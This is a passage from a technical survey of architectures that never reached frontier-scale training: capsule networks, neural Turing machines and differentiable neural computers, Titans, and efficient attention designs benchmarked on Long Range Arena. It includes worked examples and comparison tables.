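Researchers therefore changed the routing to handle larger images. *Neural Network Encapsulation* (2018) replaced the repeated rounds with a single pass through two branches and tested it on a subset of ImageNet. *STAR-CAPS* (2019), by Ahmed and Torresani, used the full dataset and reached 60.07 percent accuracy. That was the best capsule result Mitterreiter and colleagues could find in 2023, when the best transformer stood at 90.88 percent and the best convolutional network at 90.02 percent. Both of those networks were two or three years newer than the capsule network, so the gap overstates the accuracy lost by using capsules. Nobody had shown the original 2017 design working on ImageNet.

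The most favourable large-scale result came from object detection, where a network must find and label every object in a photograph. *Deformable Capsules for Object Detection* (LaLonde, Khosravan and Bagci, 2021) used COCO, a standard dataset with 80 object classes. Storing the ordinary prediction vectors for a 128 × 128 grid of positions and a batch of 32 images would have taken about 86 gigabytes of memory, when most GPUs had 12 to 24.

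"Deformable Capsules for Object Detection" uses two capsules at each position, one with 64 entries that describes an object's pose regardless of class and one with 80 entries that gives its class. Each upper capsule also learns which few lower capsules to draw on. In an example with ten upper capsules, this cuts a layer's parameters from 671 million to 64,000. The paper reports accuracy on a par with the best one-stage convolutional detectors, with fewer false positives. But a standard convolutional network extracted the features that the capsules interpreted, so this is weak evidence that capsules can replace convolution in a large network.

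### Dead capsules and missing parse trees

Computing requirements might have been a temporary obstacle. To look for a more fundamental one, Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 capsule networks with one to eight routing layers on distorted digits and on CIFAR-10. The best network at each depth scored as follows.

| Routing layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted digits | 88% | 88% | 86% | 85% | 84% | 83% |
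| CIFAR-10 | 78% | 79% | 77% | 69% | 49% | 43% |

Adding layers made these networks worse, even though depth should help a design that builds wholes out of parts. Many capsules were dead, meaning that their length stayed close to zero for every picture. In networks with four routing layers and 16 capsules in each layer but the last, 63 percent of the capsules in the fourth capsule layer were dead. In the best network with five routing layers, 29 of the 32 capsules in one layer were dead.

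Dead capsules stay dead because of how their gradients are computed. The gradient for an outgoing matrix is the signal from the layer above multiplied by the capsule's own output, so it shrinks in proportion to that output. The gradient that reaches the capsule itself depends in turn on the size of its outgoing matrices. Once the output and matrices are both small, training changes them too little to revive the capsule, and Mitterreiter and colleagues never saw a dead capsule recover. Capsules in the top layer avoid this problem because the loss acts on them directly.

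Capsule routing applies the softmax over the upper capsules, which makes starvation more likely. Each lower capsule divides a total weight of one among the upper capsules, so an upper capsule may receive almost nothing. In attention, each output's weights over the inputs sum to one, so every output receives something. According to Mitterreiter and colleagues, this is why attention does not suffer from the same problem.

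Researchers also tested whether capsule networks form a parse tree, the structure meant to justify their design, and found that they did not. In a parse tree, a part should connect to different wholes in different pictures. But each capsule in the middle layers effectively varied between fewer than two targets, out of about six or seven live ones, so the connections were almost the same for every picture. The lowest capsules were active for all pictures, although they should switch off when the part they represent is absent. Rotating or stretching a digit also changed the capsules' lengths, when it should have changed only their directions.

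Their supporting claim in the main text, that giving all connections equal strength beats routing, is weaker. On distorted digits, equal strength won by 3 to 8 points in all 21 of the best networks. On CIFAR-10, however, their own figures show routing level or ahead in all 21, and some deeper networks failed badly without it. *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (Paik, Kwak and Kim, 2019) had earlier compared five routing methods and found that they often did worse than connections of equal or random strength. Whether routing helps evidently depends on the task, as it did for Gu and colleagues.

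Everett and colleagues tested whether newer routing methods would keep capsules from dying by training three other kinds of capsule network, with one to ten intermediate layers, on five small image sets. With the 2018 clustering method and ten layers, all capsules were dead after 50 passes through a set of dog photographs, and accuracy was 11.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten breeds. A three-layer version trained on MNIST did not collapse and reached 98.7 percent. Self-routing, in which a small trained network sets the connections directly, held up best, but it did not improve with depth either. These experiments make it hard to attribute the failure reported in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* to a single routing algorithm.

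### Replies and later versions

Defenders of capsules could answer that the 2017 network was only one attempt. Mitterreiter and colleagues partly agree. They conclude that the network is an insufficient implementation of the capsule idea, and they note that capsules have no formal definition, which makes the idea hard to refute.

Better routing closed some gaps in accuracy. *Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing* (2020) reports 95.14 percent on CIFAR-10, against 95.11 percent for ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. But the capsule model extracted its features with the same family of convolutional network, so the result shows that adding capsules did not reduce accuracy. The better routing methods also moved towards attention. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer observed that STAR-Caps computes self-attention scores and yes-or-no connections instead of checking agreement over several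 rounds.

Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues (2019) dropped both routing and labels in *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders*. Their network first learns to rebuild a picture by arranging small templates, which gives it the parts and their poses. A second stage then looks for a few objects that would explain those poses. Grouping pictures by which objects were present matched the true digit for 98.7 percent of MNIST but only 55 percent of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The second stage relies on a set transformer, according to *An Evasion Attack against Stacked Capsule Autoencoder* (2020), so attention replaced routing here as well.

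Hinton (2021) proposed a different scheme, GLOM, in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*. He points out that a network with fixed wiring cannot set aside a group of neurons for each node of a part-whole tree that changes with every picture. In GLOM, every location in the picture has a vector for each level of the hierarchy, and locations that belong to the same thing should settle on the same vector. All locations on a nose would share a vector at the level of noses, and all locations on the face would share one at the level above. Groups of identical vectors then represent the nodes, so no routing is necessary.

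Hinton's GLOM paper described an idea, not a working system. *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022), a small study with ellipses, implemented one version. According to *Modern GLOM* (2026), an old problem remains unsolved. When a network represents the hierarchy internally, the vectors for different wholes tend to become identical in the higher layers. The proposed remedy is to represent the hierarchy outside the network.

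Other recent work remains small in scale. *Masked Capsule Autoencoders* (Everett, Zhong and Leontidis, 2024) improved accuracy by 9 percent by first training a capsule network to fill in hidden parts of pictures, but on a subset of ImageNet with only ten classes. *Mitigating Vanishing Activations in Deep CapsNets Using Channel Pruning* (2024) reports about 76 percent accuracy with six intermediate capsule layers and 10 percent with seven. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) proves that repeated rounds of routing converge, and observes that in most cases routing pushes connections to extremes without changing the answer. *FastCaps* (2025) pruned the network and simplified its routing to run it on reprogrammable chips. *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (August 2026) still used the 2017 routing procedure, and its largest dataset had 55,244 pictures of fruit, each 100 pixels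 square.

The closest capsules came to a language model was Heinsen's second network, which classified the sentiment of sentences from the frozen outputs of a pretrained transformer. No one is known to have trained a large network in any field with capsules at its core, or to have put capsule layers into a general-purpose model of frontier size.

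## Neural Turing machines and differentiable memory

An LSTM compresses everything it has read into one vector of fixed length. A longer vector can hold more, but the number of parameters grows with the square of its length. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) instead gave the network a separate memory, a table of numbers that can have more rows without more parameters.

An ordinary computer program reads one row of memory at a time. Gradient descent cannot gradually improve the choice of row, because there is no row between 4 and 5. "Neural Turing Machines", a paper by three researchers at Google DeepMind, therefore describes a network that reads and writes all rows at once, each in proportion to a weight. This memory is differentiable, so training can adjust the weights, because a small change in them makes a small change in the output.

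### How a head finds its row

At each time step, a controller network receives the next input and what it read from memory at the previous step. It outputs an answer and the settings for one or more read and write heads. Each head uses its settings to compute nonnegative weights that sum to one over the rows of the memory M.

1. Content addressing compares a key vector k with every row, using the cosine similarity K (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles). The strength β controls how sharply the best match wins: wᶜ(i) = exp(β·K[k, M(i)]) / Σⱼ exp(β·K[k, M(j)]).
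2. Interpolation mixes the result with the head's weights from the previous step, w′, using a gate g between 0 and 1: wᵍ(i) = g·wᶜ(i) + (1 − g)·w′(i).
3. The shift moves the weights along the rows. The controller outputs a share s for each allowed move, such as one row back, none, or one row forward: w̃(i) = Σⱼ wᵍ(j)·s(i − j). The last row leads back to the first.
4. Sharpening raises the weights to a power γ of at least 1, which undoes the blur that shifting causes: w(i) = w̃(i)^γ / Σⱼ w̃(j)^γ.

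A read head returns the weighted average of the rows, r = Σᵢ w(i)·M(i). A write head first erases and then adds, with an erase vector e (entries between 0 and 1) and an add vector a. Both operations work entry by entry:

M̃(i) = M(i)·(1 − w(i)·e), then M(i) = M̃(i) + w(i)·a

For example, take a memory with three rows, the key (1, 0), β = 5 and g = 1. Setting g = 1 means the previous weights have no effect.

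| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Similarity to the key | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Content weights | 0.876 | 0.006 | 0.118 |
| After a shift of one row forward | 0.118 | 0.876 | 0.006 |
| After sharpening with γ = 2 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.000 |

A purely content-based read uses the third line of the table and returns 0.876·(1, 0) + 0.006·(0, 1) + 0.118·(0.6, 0.8), or about (0.95, 0.10). That is close to row 1, with a little of row 3 mixed in. With β = 1 the result would be much blurrier, at (0.69, 0.44). If the head also shifts and sharpens, it moves from the row it found by content to the next one and returns about (0.02, 0.98), which is almost exactly row 2.

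Writing with the final weights, the erase vector e = (1, 1) and the add vector a = (−1, 0) changes row 2 to (−0.98, 0.02). It also changes row 1 from (1, 0) to (0.96, 0), so a blurred write slightly damages data in other rows.

### Copying, recall and sorting

Graves and colleagues tested the design on small synthetic problems, with a memory of 128 rows of 20 numbers. In the copying task, the network received a series of random eight-bit vectors and had to reproduce it. In associative recall, it received several items of 18 random bits, then one of them again, and had to output the item that followed it. In priority sort, it received 20 vectors, each with a priority, and had to output the top 16 in order of priority.

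| Task | Lengths in training | Longest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 to 20 vectors | 120 vectors | Very few mistakes up to 50; at 120, one vector appeared twice and pushed the rest a place back |
| Repeated copy | 1 to 10 vectors, 1 to 10 times | About twice as many of either | Mostly correct copies, but no correct signal to stop |
| Associative recall | 2 to 6 items | 15 items | Nearly perfect up to 12; average loss below 1 bit at 15 |
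| Priority sort | 20 vectors in, 16 out | No longer test | Much lower loss than the LSTM |

The comparison LSTM also learned to copy sequences of up to 20 vectors but failed soon beyond that length, although it had 1.35 million parameters and the smallest neural Turing machine had 17,000. In associative recall, the neural Turing machine came close to zero loss after about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not done so after a million.

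The researchers could also see how the network solved a task by inspecting its memory. To copy a sequence, it wrote each vector to the next row, jumped back to the start and read the rows in order. For associative recall, it wrote a compressed summary after each item. When given a query, it looked up the query's summary by content and shifted one row forward, as in the example above.

The network copied sequences six times longer than any in training, which is good evidence that it had learned a procedure. But these tasks need exactly the kind of storage that the design provides. In a fifth task, the one most similar to language modelling, the network predicted the next bit of a sequence from earlier patterns, and its advantage over the LSTM was small.

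### The differentiable neural computer

Two years later, the DeepMind group published a successor in *Nature*, the differentiable neural computer. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) lists three drawbacks of the earlier machine. It had no safeguard against overwriting data it still needed. It could not free rows for reuse, so a long input would fill the memory. And when a write head jumped to another part of the memory, the network could no longer recover the order of its writes.

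The new design gives each row a usage value u between 0 and 1. Writing to a row raises the value, and the controller can lower it after a read. To find free space, the network sorts the rows from least to most used and gives the j-th row in that order the weight (1 − uⱼ)·u₁·u₂·…·uⱼ₋₁. If three rows have usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0, so most of the new data goes to the least-used row.

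A table of temporal links, L, records the order of writes. Its entry L[i, j] is close to 1 if the network wrote to row i directly after row j. Multiplying a head's read weights by L moves them to whatever the network wrote next, and multiplying by the transposed table moves them back. Each read head combines lookup by content with steps forward and backward along the links.

The researchers tested question answering on bAbI, a set of 20 types of computer-generated questions about very short stories, with a vocabulary of 156 words. A typical question asks where a football is after John picks it up in the playground. The best of 20 training runs got 3.8 percent of the questions wrong, compared with 7.5 percent for the best earlier system trained on all types together.

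They also trained networks on random graphs, sets of points joined by labelled links, and tested them without further training on part of the London Underground map and an invented family tree. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) gives an example of a route question that starts at Bond Street and takes the Central line for one stop, the Circle line for four and the Jubilee line for two. The network answered 98.8 percent of such seven-step route questions correctly. It found the shortest path between stations four steps apart in 55.3 percent of cases and inferred family relationships such as "maternal great uncle" in 81.8 percent. The best LSTM averaged only 37 percent on the easiest level of the route task after almost two million training examples.

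These problems were still small and used at most 512 rows of memory. Graves and colleagues expected real data to require thousands or millions of rows. Every task except bAbI also needed a curriculum, in which training started with easy examples and gradually moved to harder ones.

### Reading every row, one step at a time

Every read and write involves all the rows, so the computation per step grows with the size of the memory. Training also needs the memory's contents at every past step to compute gradients, and a simple implementation keeps a full copy for each. Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) measured the time and computer memory this takes in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*. With a million rows, the forward and backward pass for a single step took a neural Turing machine 12 seconds. Training on a sequence of 100 steps used about 30 MiB of computer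 memory with 64 rows and 29 GiB with 64,000.

The alternative, sparse access memory, reads only the few rows that best match the key, usually four or eight, and finds them with a search index instead of checking every row. It writes only to the rows it has just read or to the row that has gone unused the longest. It stores a list of changes instead of copies of the memory, and undoes them one by one when it computes gradients. This cut the time from 12 seconds to 7 milliseconds and memory use from 29 GiB to 7.8 MiB, plus 53 MiB to set up the network.

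The sparse network learned copying about as well as the full versions and learned recall and sorting faster. After training on recall sequences of up to 10,000 steps, it still did much better than chance on sequences of 200,000. Rae and colleagues also built a sparse differentiable neural computer, which ran about 440 times faster than the original with 2,048 rows of memory. By the end of 2016, researchers had a workable way to avoid accessing every row, but the design did not spread.

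The sparse version still has to process text one token at a time, because what a head reads depends on what the network wrote one step earlier, and the controller needs that reading to produce its next key. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 sequential steps, however many processors are available, while a transformer processes all the tokens of a training text in parallel.

In *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, Faria and Candido Junior (2026) describe these sequential operations as a major limit on training at scale. In their version, head movements depend only on the current input, so a computer can combine the steps in parallel. It ran up to ten times faster and reached perfect accuracy on sequences longer than those in training. However, the tasks were all synthetic, and the speedup required giving up content addressing, so a head can only step from row to row.

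### Unstable training

The 2014 paper came without code and left several choices open, such as what the memory contains before the first input. *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (Collier and Beel, 2018) examined seven public implementations. Users of three of them had reported that gradients sometimes turned into invalid numbers and training failed. Others learned slowly or had no reported learning speed.

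Collier and Beel compared three ways of filling the initial memory, with ten training runs for each. When every entry started at 0.000001, the network learned to copy about 3.5 times faster than when the starting values were learned. With random starting values, which five of the seven implementations used, it did not learn to copy in the allotted time. Their final version learned at about the speed the original paper had reported, so the published results could be reproduced but were sensitive to how the memory was initialized. Faria and Candido Junior found another cause of invalid numbers in the sharpening step, where a large exponent can make every weight round to zero and cause a division by zero.

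The differentiable neural computer had similar trouble. Rae and colleagues trained each model on bAbI 15 times and reported both the best run and the average.

| Model | Error, best run | Error, average of 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| Neural Turing machine | 17.5% | 26.6% |
| Differentiable neural computer | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| Sparse access memory | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Sparse differentiable neural computer | 2.9% | 6.4% |

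Averaged across training runs, the neural Turing machine barely beat the LSTM, and the differentiable neural computer made more than twice as many errors as in its best run. The best-run figures alone therefore overstate how well both architectures typically performed. This variation matters even more at large scale, because a company cannot repeat a frontier training run 15 times and keep the best result.

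Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, studied why runs of the same model differed so much. The controller has a direct path to the output as well as one through the memory. At the start of training the memory returns mostly noise, so they suspected that some networks learn to use the direct path and ignore the memory. In failed runs the memory had almost no influence on the answers.

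To fix this, they switched off random parts of the direct path during training and rescaled the signals. Together with other changes, this improved the bAbI results by 80 percent and cut the variation between runs by up to 90 percent. The original design also took four times as long per training example as an LSTM, and its temporal links used half of the computer memory. Franke and colleagues removed the links because they made little difference on bAbI. The new version achieved only what they called passable results on questions about real news articles.

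### Attention as a read-only memory

Memory networks, another design from 2014 and 2015, lacked most of this machinery. According to Rae and colleagues, a memory network loads a text into memory once, then searches it by content several times to answer a question, without ever changing what is stored. The earlier system with 7.5 percent error on bAbI was a memory network.

Attention in a transformer works in much the same way. The query replaces the key vector k, and the fixed factor 1/√d replaces the adjustable strength β. The main difference in the lookup is that attention has separate keys and values, whereas a neural Turing machine uses each row as both. The context can therefore be described as a memory with one row per token, which later tokens can read but not change.

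This description is accurate for reading by content but leaves out much of the 2014 design.

| Ability | Neural Turing machine and successor | Full attention |
|---|---|---|
| Find a row by content | Yes | Yes |
| Step to a neighbouring row | Yes, by shifts or links | Only indirectly, through position information in the vectors |
| Write | To any row | One new row for each token |
| Erase or revise | Yes | No |
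| Size of the memory | Fixed in advance | Grows with the text |

A language model can correct an earlier statement by generating a new one, but the old tokens stay in the context and take up space. Sliding-window attention bounds the memory, but it drops the oldest tokens whether or not they matter. Linear attention also bounds the memory, as the next section explains.

How much was lost by keeping only attention depends on the task. Franke and colleagues found that the differentiable neural computer read only by content addressing when it answered bAbI questions, and they could see little purpose in how it set its gates for freeing and writing. Attention kept content addressing, the part that mattered for those questions. Erasing becomes necessary when more data must pass through the memory than it can hold. In one experiment, Graves and colleagues had their network copy ten sequences totaling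 50 vectors using only ten rows of memory, and it learned to free each row after reading it and reuse it.

Most of the difficulties described above came with writing to memory. Tokens already in a transformer's context do not change, so it can compute all its reads at once and needs no copy of the memory at every step. It also does not have to learn what to store. Reading every row cannot fully explain why these machines lost to the transformer, because full attention also reads every earlier token. On a long text, a machine with 128 rows would even do fewer comparisons per token.

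*Neural Attention Memory* (2023) extends attention with a write operation that uses the same mathematics, then uses it to build a machine modeled on the neural Turing machine. The machine's heads can step left or right, stay in place, or jump to a row that matches a query.

There is no public record of a large language model built around a neural Turing machine or a differentiable neural computer. These architectures fit two of the five endings, because nobody trained them beyond small scale and another method came to do most of what they were designed for.

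### Titans and memory updated while the model runs

Since late 2024, researchers have returned to memory that a model can rewrite. The best-known design is Titans, which Behrouz and colleagues at Google published at the end of that year. A transformer's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but Titans adds a memory module that stores information by updating its own parameters as the model reads.

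*Titans Revisited* (2025) describes a model with three parts: a transformer with local attention as short-term memory, the long-term memory module, and a set of learned vectors that stay the same for every text. The model reads text in chunks and updates the long-term memory by a rule that depends on how surprising the input is. The module carries information from one chunk to the next.

The update rule resembles the old erase and add operations, as *Decision Titan* (2026) explains. A forgetting gate controls how much of the old memory survives, and momentum carries part of the previous updates into the new one. The model learns to set both according to the input. Unlike with full attention, the memory stays the same size however long the text is.

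The module can provide extra context for attention, run in parallel with attention and scale the result, or form its own layer. According to *Decision Titan*, Behrouz and colleagues found that their changes improved recall from long texts compared with an earlier design of the same family. *Decision Titan* applies the idea to reinforcement learning from recorded data.

There is little independent evidence on Titans. *Titans Revisited* presents a small reimplementation because the original paper had no code and left several design choices unclear, which made its results hard to reproduce. Collier and Beel had made the same complaint about neural Turing machines seven years earlier.

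*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a test of Titans with vectors of only 128 entries and 10 to 50 facts. The model stored every fact, but it could complete only 0 to 40 percent of them when asked, and it chose the right answer from a list in 45 to 85 percent of cases. The proposed explanation is that facts stored in the same parameters interfere with one another. A rival system that keeps each fact at an exact address scored 100 percent throughout. (Engram lookup tables, covered with RETRO below, also use exact addresses.)

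That comparison deserves little weight. The developers of the rival system ran it, they credited Titans to the wrong researchers, and the small network they used may have had too little training to learn how to retrieve what it stored. The comparison cannot show how Titans would perform in a model with billions of parameters. Titans is also less than two years old, so it is far too early to class it with the neural Turing machine as an architecture that did not reach frontier training.

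## Efficient attention designs from 2019 to 2022

Efficient attention designs change one step of the transformer, the table of scores that compares every token with every earlier one. Because the table grows with the square of the text's length, researchers proposed many ways to avoid computing all of it. *Efficient Transformers* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) sorted the proposals by mechanism. When the survey came out, nearly a dozen new designs had appeared within six months, and its March 2022 revision lists 26.

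| Mechanism | Design | Cost for n tokens | Can generate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | Sparse Transformer (2019) | n√n | Yes |
| Fixed pattern with global tokens | Longformer (2020) | n·(k + m) | Yes |
| Fixed pattern with global tokens and random links | BigBird (2020) | n | No |
| Learned pattern, by hashing | Reformer (2020) | n log n | Yes |
| Low-rank projection | Linformer (2020) | n | No |
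| Kernel | Linear transformer (2020) | n | Yes |
| Kernel | Performer (2020) | n | Yes |

For Longformer, k is the window size and m is the number of global tokens. The last column matters because a language model must predict each token using only earlier ones. A design that cannot hide later tokens is still useful for tasks such as classifying a finished document.

The survey also covers designs that pass information from one block of text to the next, shorten the sequence between layers, or add a few memory vectors that every token can attend to. Its categories overlap. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses broader ones, with both fixed and learned patterns under sparse attention and the kernel designs under linear attention.

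### Fixed patterns

In *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, Child, Gray and colleagues (2019) first inspected a 128-layer transformer with full attention that they had trained on small images. In most layers, each position gave noticeable weight to only a few others, which suggested that a network could skip most comparisons without losing much. However, the patterns in some layers depended on the image, and no fixed rule could reproduce them.

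The Sparse Transformer, from OpenAI, splits full attention into two operations that take less compute. In the strided version, one operation covers the last l tokens and the other covers every l-th token back to the beginning, with l close to √n for a sequence of n tokens. Information can then travel from any token to any later one in two layers. Suppose l = 128 and information has to travel from token 300 to token 1,000. Token 360 is within 128 places of token 300, so it can attend to it in one layer. Token 1,000 is exactly five strides after token 360, so it can attend to token 360 in the next. Token 1,000 makes about 135 comparisons across the two layers, compared with about 1,000 in a single layer of full attention.

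Strided attention suits images because a stride as long as a row of pixels lands on the pixel directly above. Text has no such regularity, so Child and colleagues designed a second pattern for it, called fixed attention. It divides the text into blocks of l tokens, and the last c positions of each block act as summaries that all later tokens can attend to. Their Wikipedia test used l = 128 and c = 32, so each token still attended to a quarter of the positions in earlier blocks. With that ratio, computation grows quadratically with text length unless the blocks grow too.

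| Pattern | Loss on Wikipedia text (12,288 tokens) | Speed relative to full attention | Loss on pictures (3,072 tokens) | Speed relative to full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.00 | 1 | 2.82 | 1 |
| Fixed | 0.99 | 2.4 | 2.85 | 1.1 |
| Strided | 1.13 | 3.7 | 2.80 | 1.4 |

Sparse attention did not reduce quality when the pattern suited the data, but the wrong pattern raised the loss on text by 13 percent. Memory also remained a limit. On recordings of classical music, a model that fitted on one GPU could have 152 million parameters with sequences of 65,536 steps, but only 3 million with sequences of a million steps, and the loss rose from 1.97 to 2.99 bits per byte.

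Longformer extends this approach with gapped windows, which reach further for the same number of comparisons. The windows widen towards the upper layers. For classification, it adds a few global tokens that have access to the whole input. BigBird combines a sliding window, global tokens taken from the text itself, and a fixed set of randomly chosen tokens for each query. According to the survey by Tay and colleagues, BigBird cannot generate text token by token, so it suits only tasks where the whole input is available at the start.

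### Hashing and low-rank projection

A fixed pattern ignores what the tokens contain. Reformer instead tries to find the keys that would receive high scores anyway, using a hash function that usually puts similar vectors in the same bucket. It multiplies a vector x by a random matrix R, appends the negatives of the results, and takes the position of the largest entry as the bucket number:

h(x) = argmax([xR; −xR])

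This example assumes for simplicity that R leaves vectors unchanged. The vector (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.9, 0.2, −0.9, −0.2), whose largest entry is the first, so it goes into bucket 1. The vector (0.8, 0.4) also goes into bucket 1, and (−0.1, 0.95) goes into bucket 2. Reformer uses a single vector as both query and key for each token. It sorts the tokens by bucket, cuts the sorted list into chunks, and compares each token only with members of its bucket in the same chunk and the previous one.

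Hashing sometimes puts similar vectors in different buckets. For example, (0.7, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.7) fall into buckets 1 and 2. Repeating the hash with other random matrices reduces such errors but adds computation. Reformer also uses reversible layers, which allow a layer's outputs to be reconstructed from those of the next layer instead of stored.

Linformer shortens the list of keys. It rests on the assumption that the n × n table of scores has low rank, meaning that a small number of patterns combine to give all its rows. Two learned matrices, E and F, each with k rows and n columns, compress the n keys and n values into k mixtures:

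softmax(Q(EK)ᵀ/√d) FV

Linformer's attention table has n × k entries instead of n × n. With 4,096 tokens and k = 256, that is about one million entries instead of 17 million. But each of the k mixtures contains tokens from the whole text, including later ones, and the model has no easy way to remove them. This rules Linformer out for ordinary language models, which must predict each token from earlier ones only.

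### Linear attention

Kernel methods avoid the table altogether by changing the order of multiplication. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, gave the simplest derivation. In full attention, the output for token i is a weighted average of the values of the tokens up to i:

yᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), with j running from 1 to i

The exponential ties each query to each key, so the network has to compute every pair. Now replace it with a product of two vectors, φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ), where the feature map φ turns any vector into one with positive entries:

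yᵢ = Σⱼ (φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ / Σⱼ φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ)

The query's part, φ(qᵢ), is the same for every j, so it can move outside both sums:

yᵢ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀSᵢ / φ(qᵢ)ᵀzᵢ, where Sᵢ = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ and zᵢ = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)

Neither sum depends on the query, and each is a running total. When a new token arrives, the network adds one term to each:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ and zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)

This is a recurrence, as in an LSTM. The sizes of the matrix S and the vector z don't depend on sequence length, so the work per token is constant and the total work grows linearly with length. In matrix notation, the saving comes from computing φ(Q)(φ(K)ᵀV) instead of (φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ)V.

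No finite feature map reproduces the exponential exactly. Katharopoulos and colleagues instead used φ(x) = elu(x) + 1, which equals eˣ for negative entries and x + 1 for positive ones. Performer approximates the exponential by multiplying queries and keys by a random matrix and applying a simple function to the result. More rows in the random matrix give a better approximation but require more computation.

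### What a fixed-size memory loses

Suppose three tokens have keys with the feature vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and each value is a single number. If the values are 10, 20 and 60, the memory S holds 10 + 60 = 70 and 20 + 60 = 80. If the values are 20, 30 and 50, S also holds 70 and 80. The vector z is (2, 2) in both cases too, so no later query can distinguish the two texts. A query with the features (1, 0), aimed at the first token, returns 70/2 = 35 for both.

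Full attention keeps the three keys separate. With the query (5, −5) and no division by √d, the first token gets 99.3 percent of the weight, so the output for the first text is 10.3, close to the correct 10.

In general, a memory with D features per key can return at most D arbitrary values exactly, so linear attention with 64 features reaches that limit after 64 tokens. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) calls the result interference, because a query for one value also retrieves parts of other values with similar keys. The simple version of linear attention only adds to its memory, so interference gets worse as the text gets longer. The neural Turing machine had an erase operation to deal with this, and later forms of linear attention brought one back.

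Interference matters less for some tasks than others. Katharopoulos and colleagues compared their linear transformer with full attention and Reformer (four rounds of hashing) on three tasks. Lower numbers are better on all three.

| Task | Full attention | Linear attention | Reformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating handwritten digits, bits per pixel | 0.621 | 0.644 | 0.676 |
| Generating small colour pictures, bits per colour value, one week on one GPU | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.51 |
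| Recognising speech, error per speech sound | 5.12% | 8.08% | 9.33% |

Linear attention outperformed full attention on colour images because it completed three times as much training in one week. On speech, it made 58 percent more errors than full attention, though each pass through the data took less than a third of the time.

Katharopoulos and colleagues reported that their linear transformer generated colour pictures over 4,000 times faster than a full-attention model, but this figure depends on the baseline. The full-attention model recomputed the keys and values of all earlier pixels for each new one. A transformer that stores them is faster, and the researchers compared their model with such a version separately, in the supplement. The linear model's main advantage is that its memory use does not grow as it generates an image, so one GPU could generate 10,000 handwritten digits at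 once.

### Long Range Arena

By late 2020 nearly every design had its own benchmarks, so no one could rank them. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) introduced a common test of six tasks and used it to compare nine efficient designs, an ordinary transformer and a simple local-attention baseline.

| Task | Input length | What the model must decide | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
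| ListOps | Up to 2,000 | Result of nested operations on digits, such as a maximum of medians | 10% |
| Text | 4,000 characters | Whether a film review is positive | 50% |
| Retrieval | Two texts of 4,000 characters | Whether a citation links two papers | 50% |
| Image | 1,024 pixels | Which of ten classes a grey picture shows | 10% |
| Pathfinder | 1,024 pixels | Whether a dashed line connects two dots | 50% |
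| Path-X | 16,384 pixels | The same, in a larger picture | 50% |

No model learned Path-X, so Tay and colleagues left it out of the average. The table below ranks the designs covered here. Its fourth column shows the average without ListOps, and its last two columns come from a separate speed test on inputs of 4,000 tokens.

| Design | ListOps | Average of five tasks | Average without ListOps | Steps per second | Memory (GB) |
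|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird | 36.1% | 55.0% | 59.8% | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary transformer | 36.4% | 54.4% | 58.9% | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| Longformer | 35.6% | 53.5% | 57.9% | – | – |
| Performer | 18.0% | 51.4% | 59.8% | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Linformer | 35.7% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Sparse Transformer | 17.1% | 51.2% | 59.8% | – | – |
| Reformer | 37.3% | 50.7% | 54.0% | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Linear transformer | 16.1% | 50.6% | 59.2% | 7.8 | 1.0 |

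Much of this ranking depends on one task, ListOps. Performer, the Sparse Transformer and the linear transformer scored little better than chance on it but did well on the other tasks. If ListOps is left out, the linear transformer moves from last place to fourth, ahead of the ordinary transformer. Differences like these were not a good basis for choosing a large model's architecture, and Tay and colleagues did not suggest using them that way. They gave all models the same settings and warned that careful tuning might change the ranking.

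At 4,000 tokens, Performer was almost six times as fast as full attention and used a ninth of the memory, but at 1,000 tokens it was only 1.2 times as fast. Reformer saved memory but was slower than full attention at every length tested.

The benchmark also differs from language modelling in two ways. Every task gives the model the whole input at once, so the scores don't measure whether a design can generate text. Every model also trains from scratch, because Tay and colleagues excluded pretraining to limit the compute needed and to separate the merits of an architecture from the benefits of extra data.

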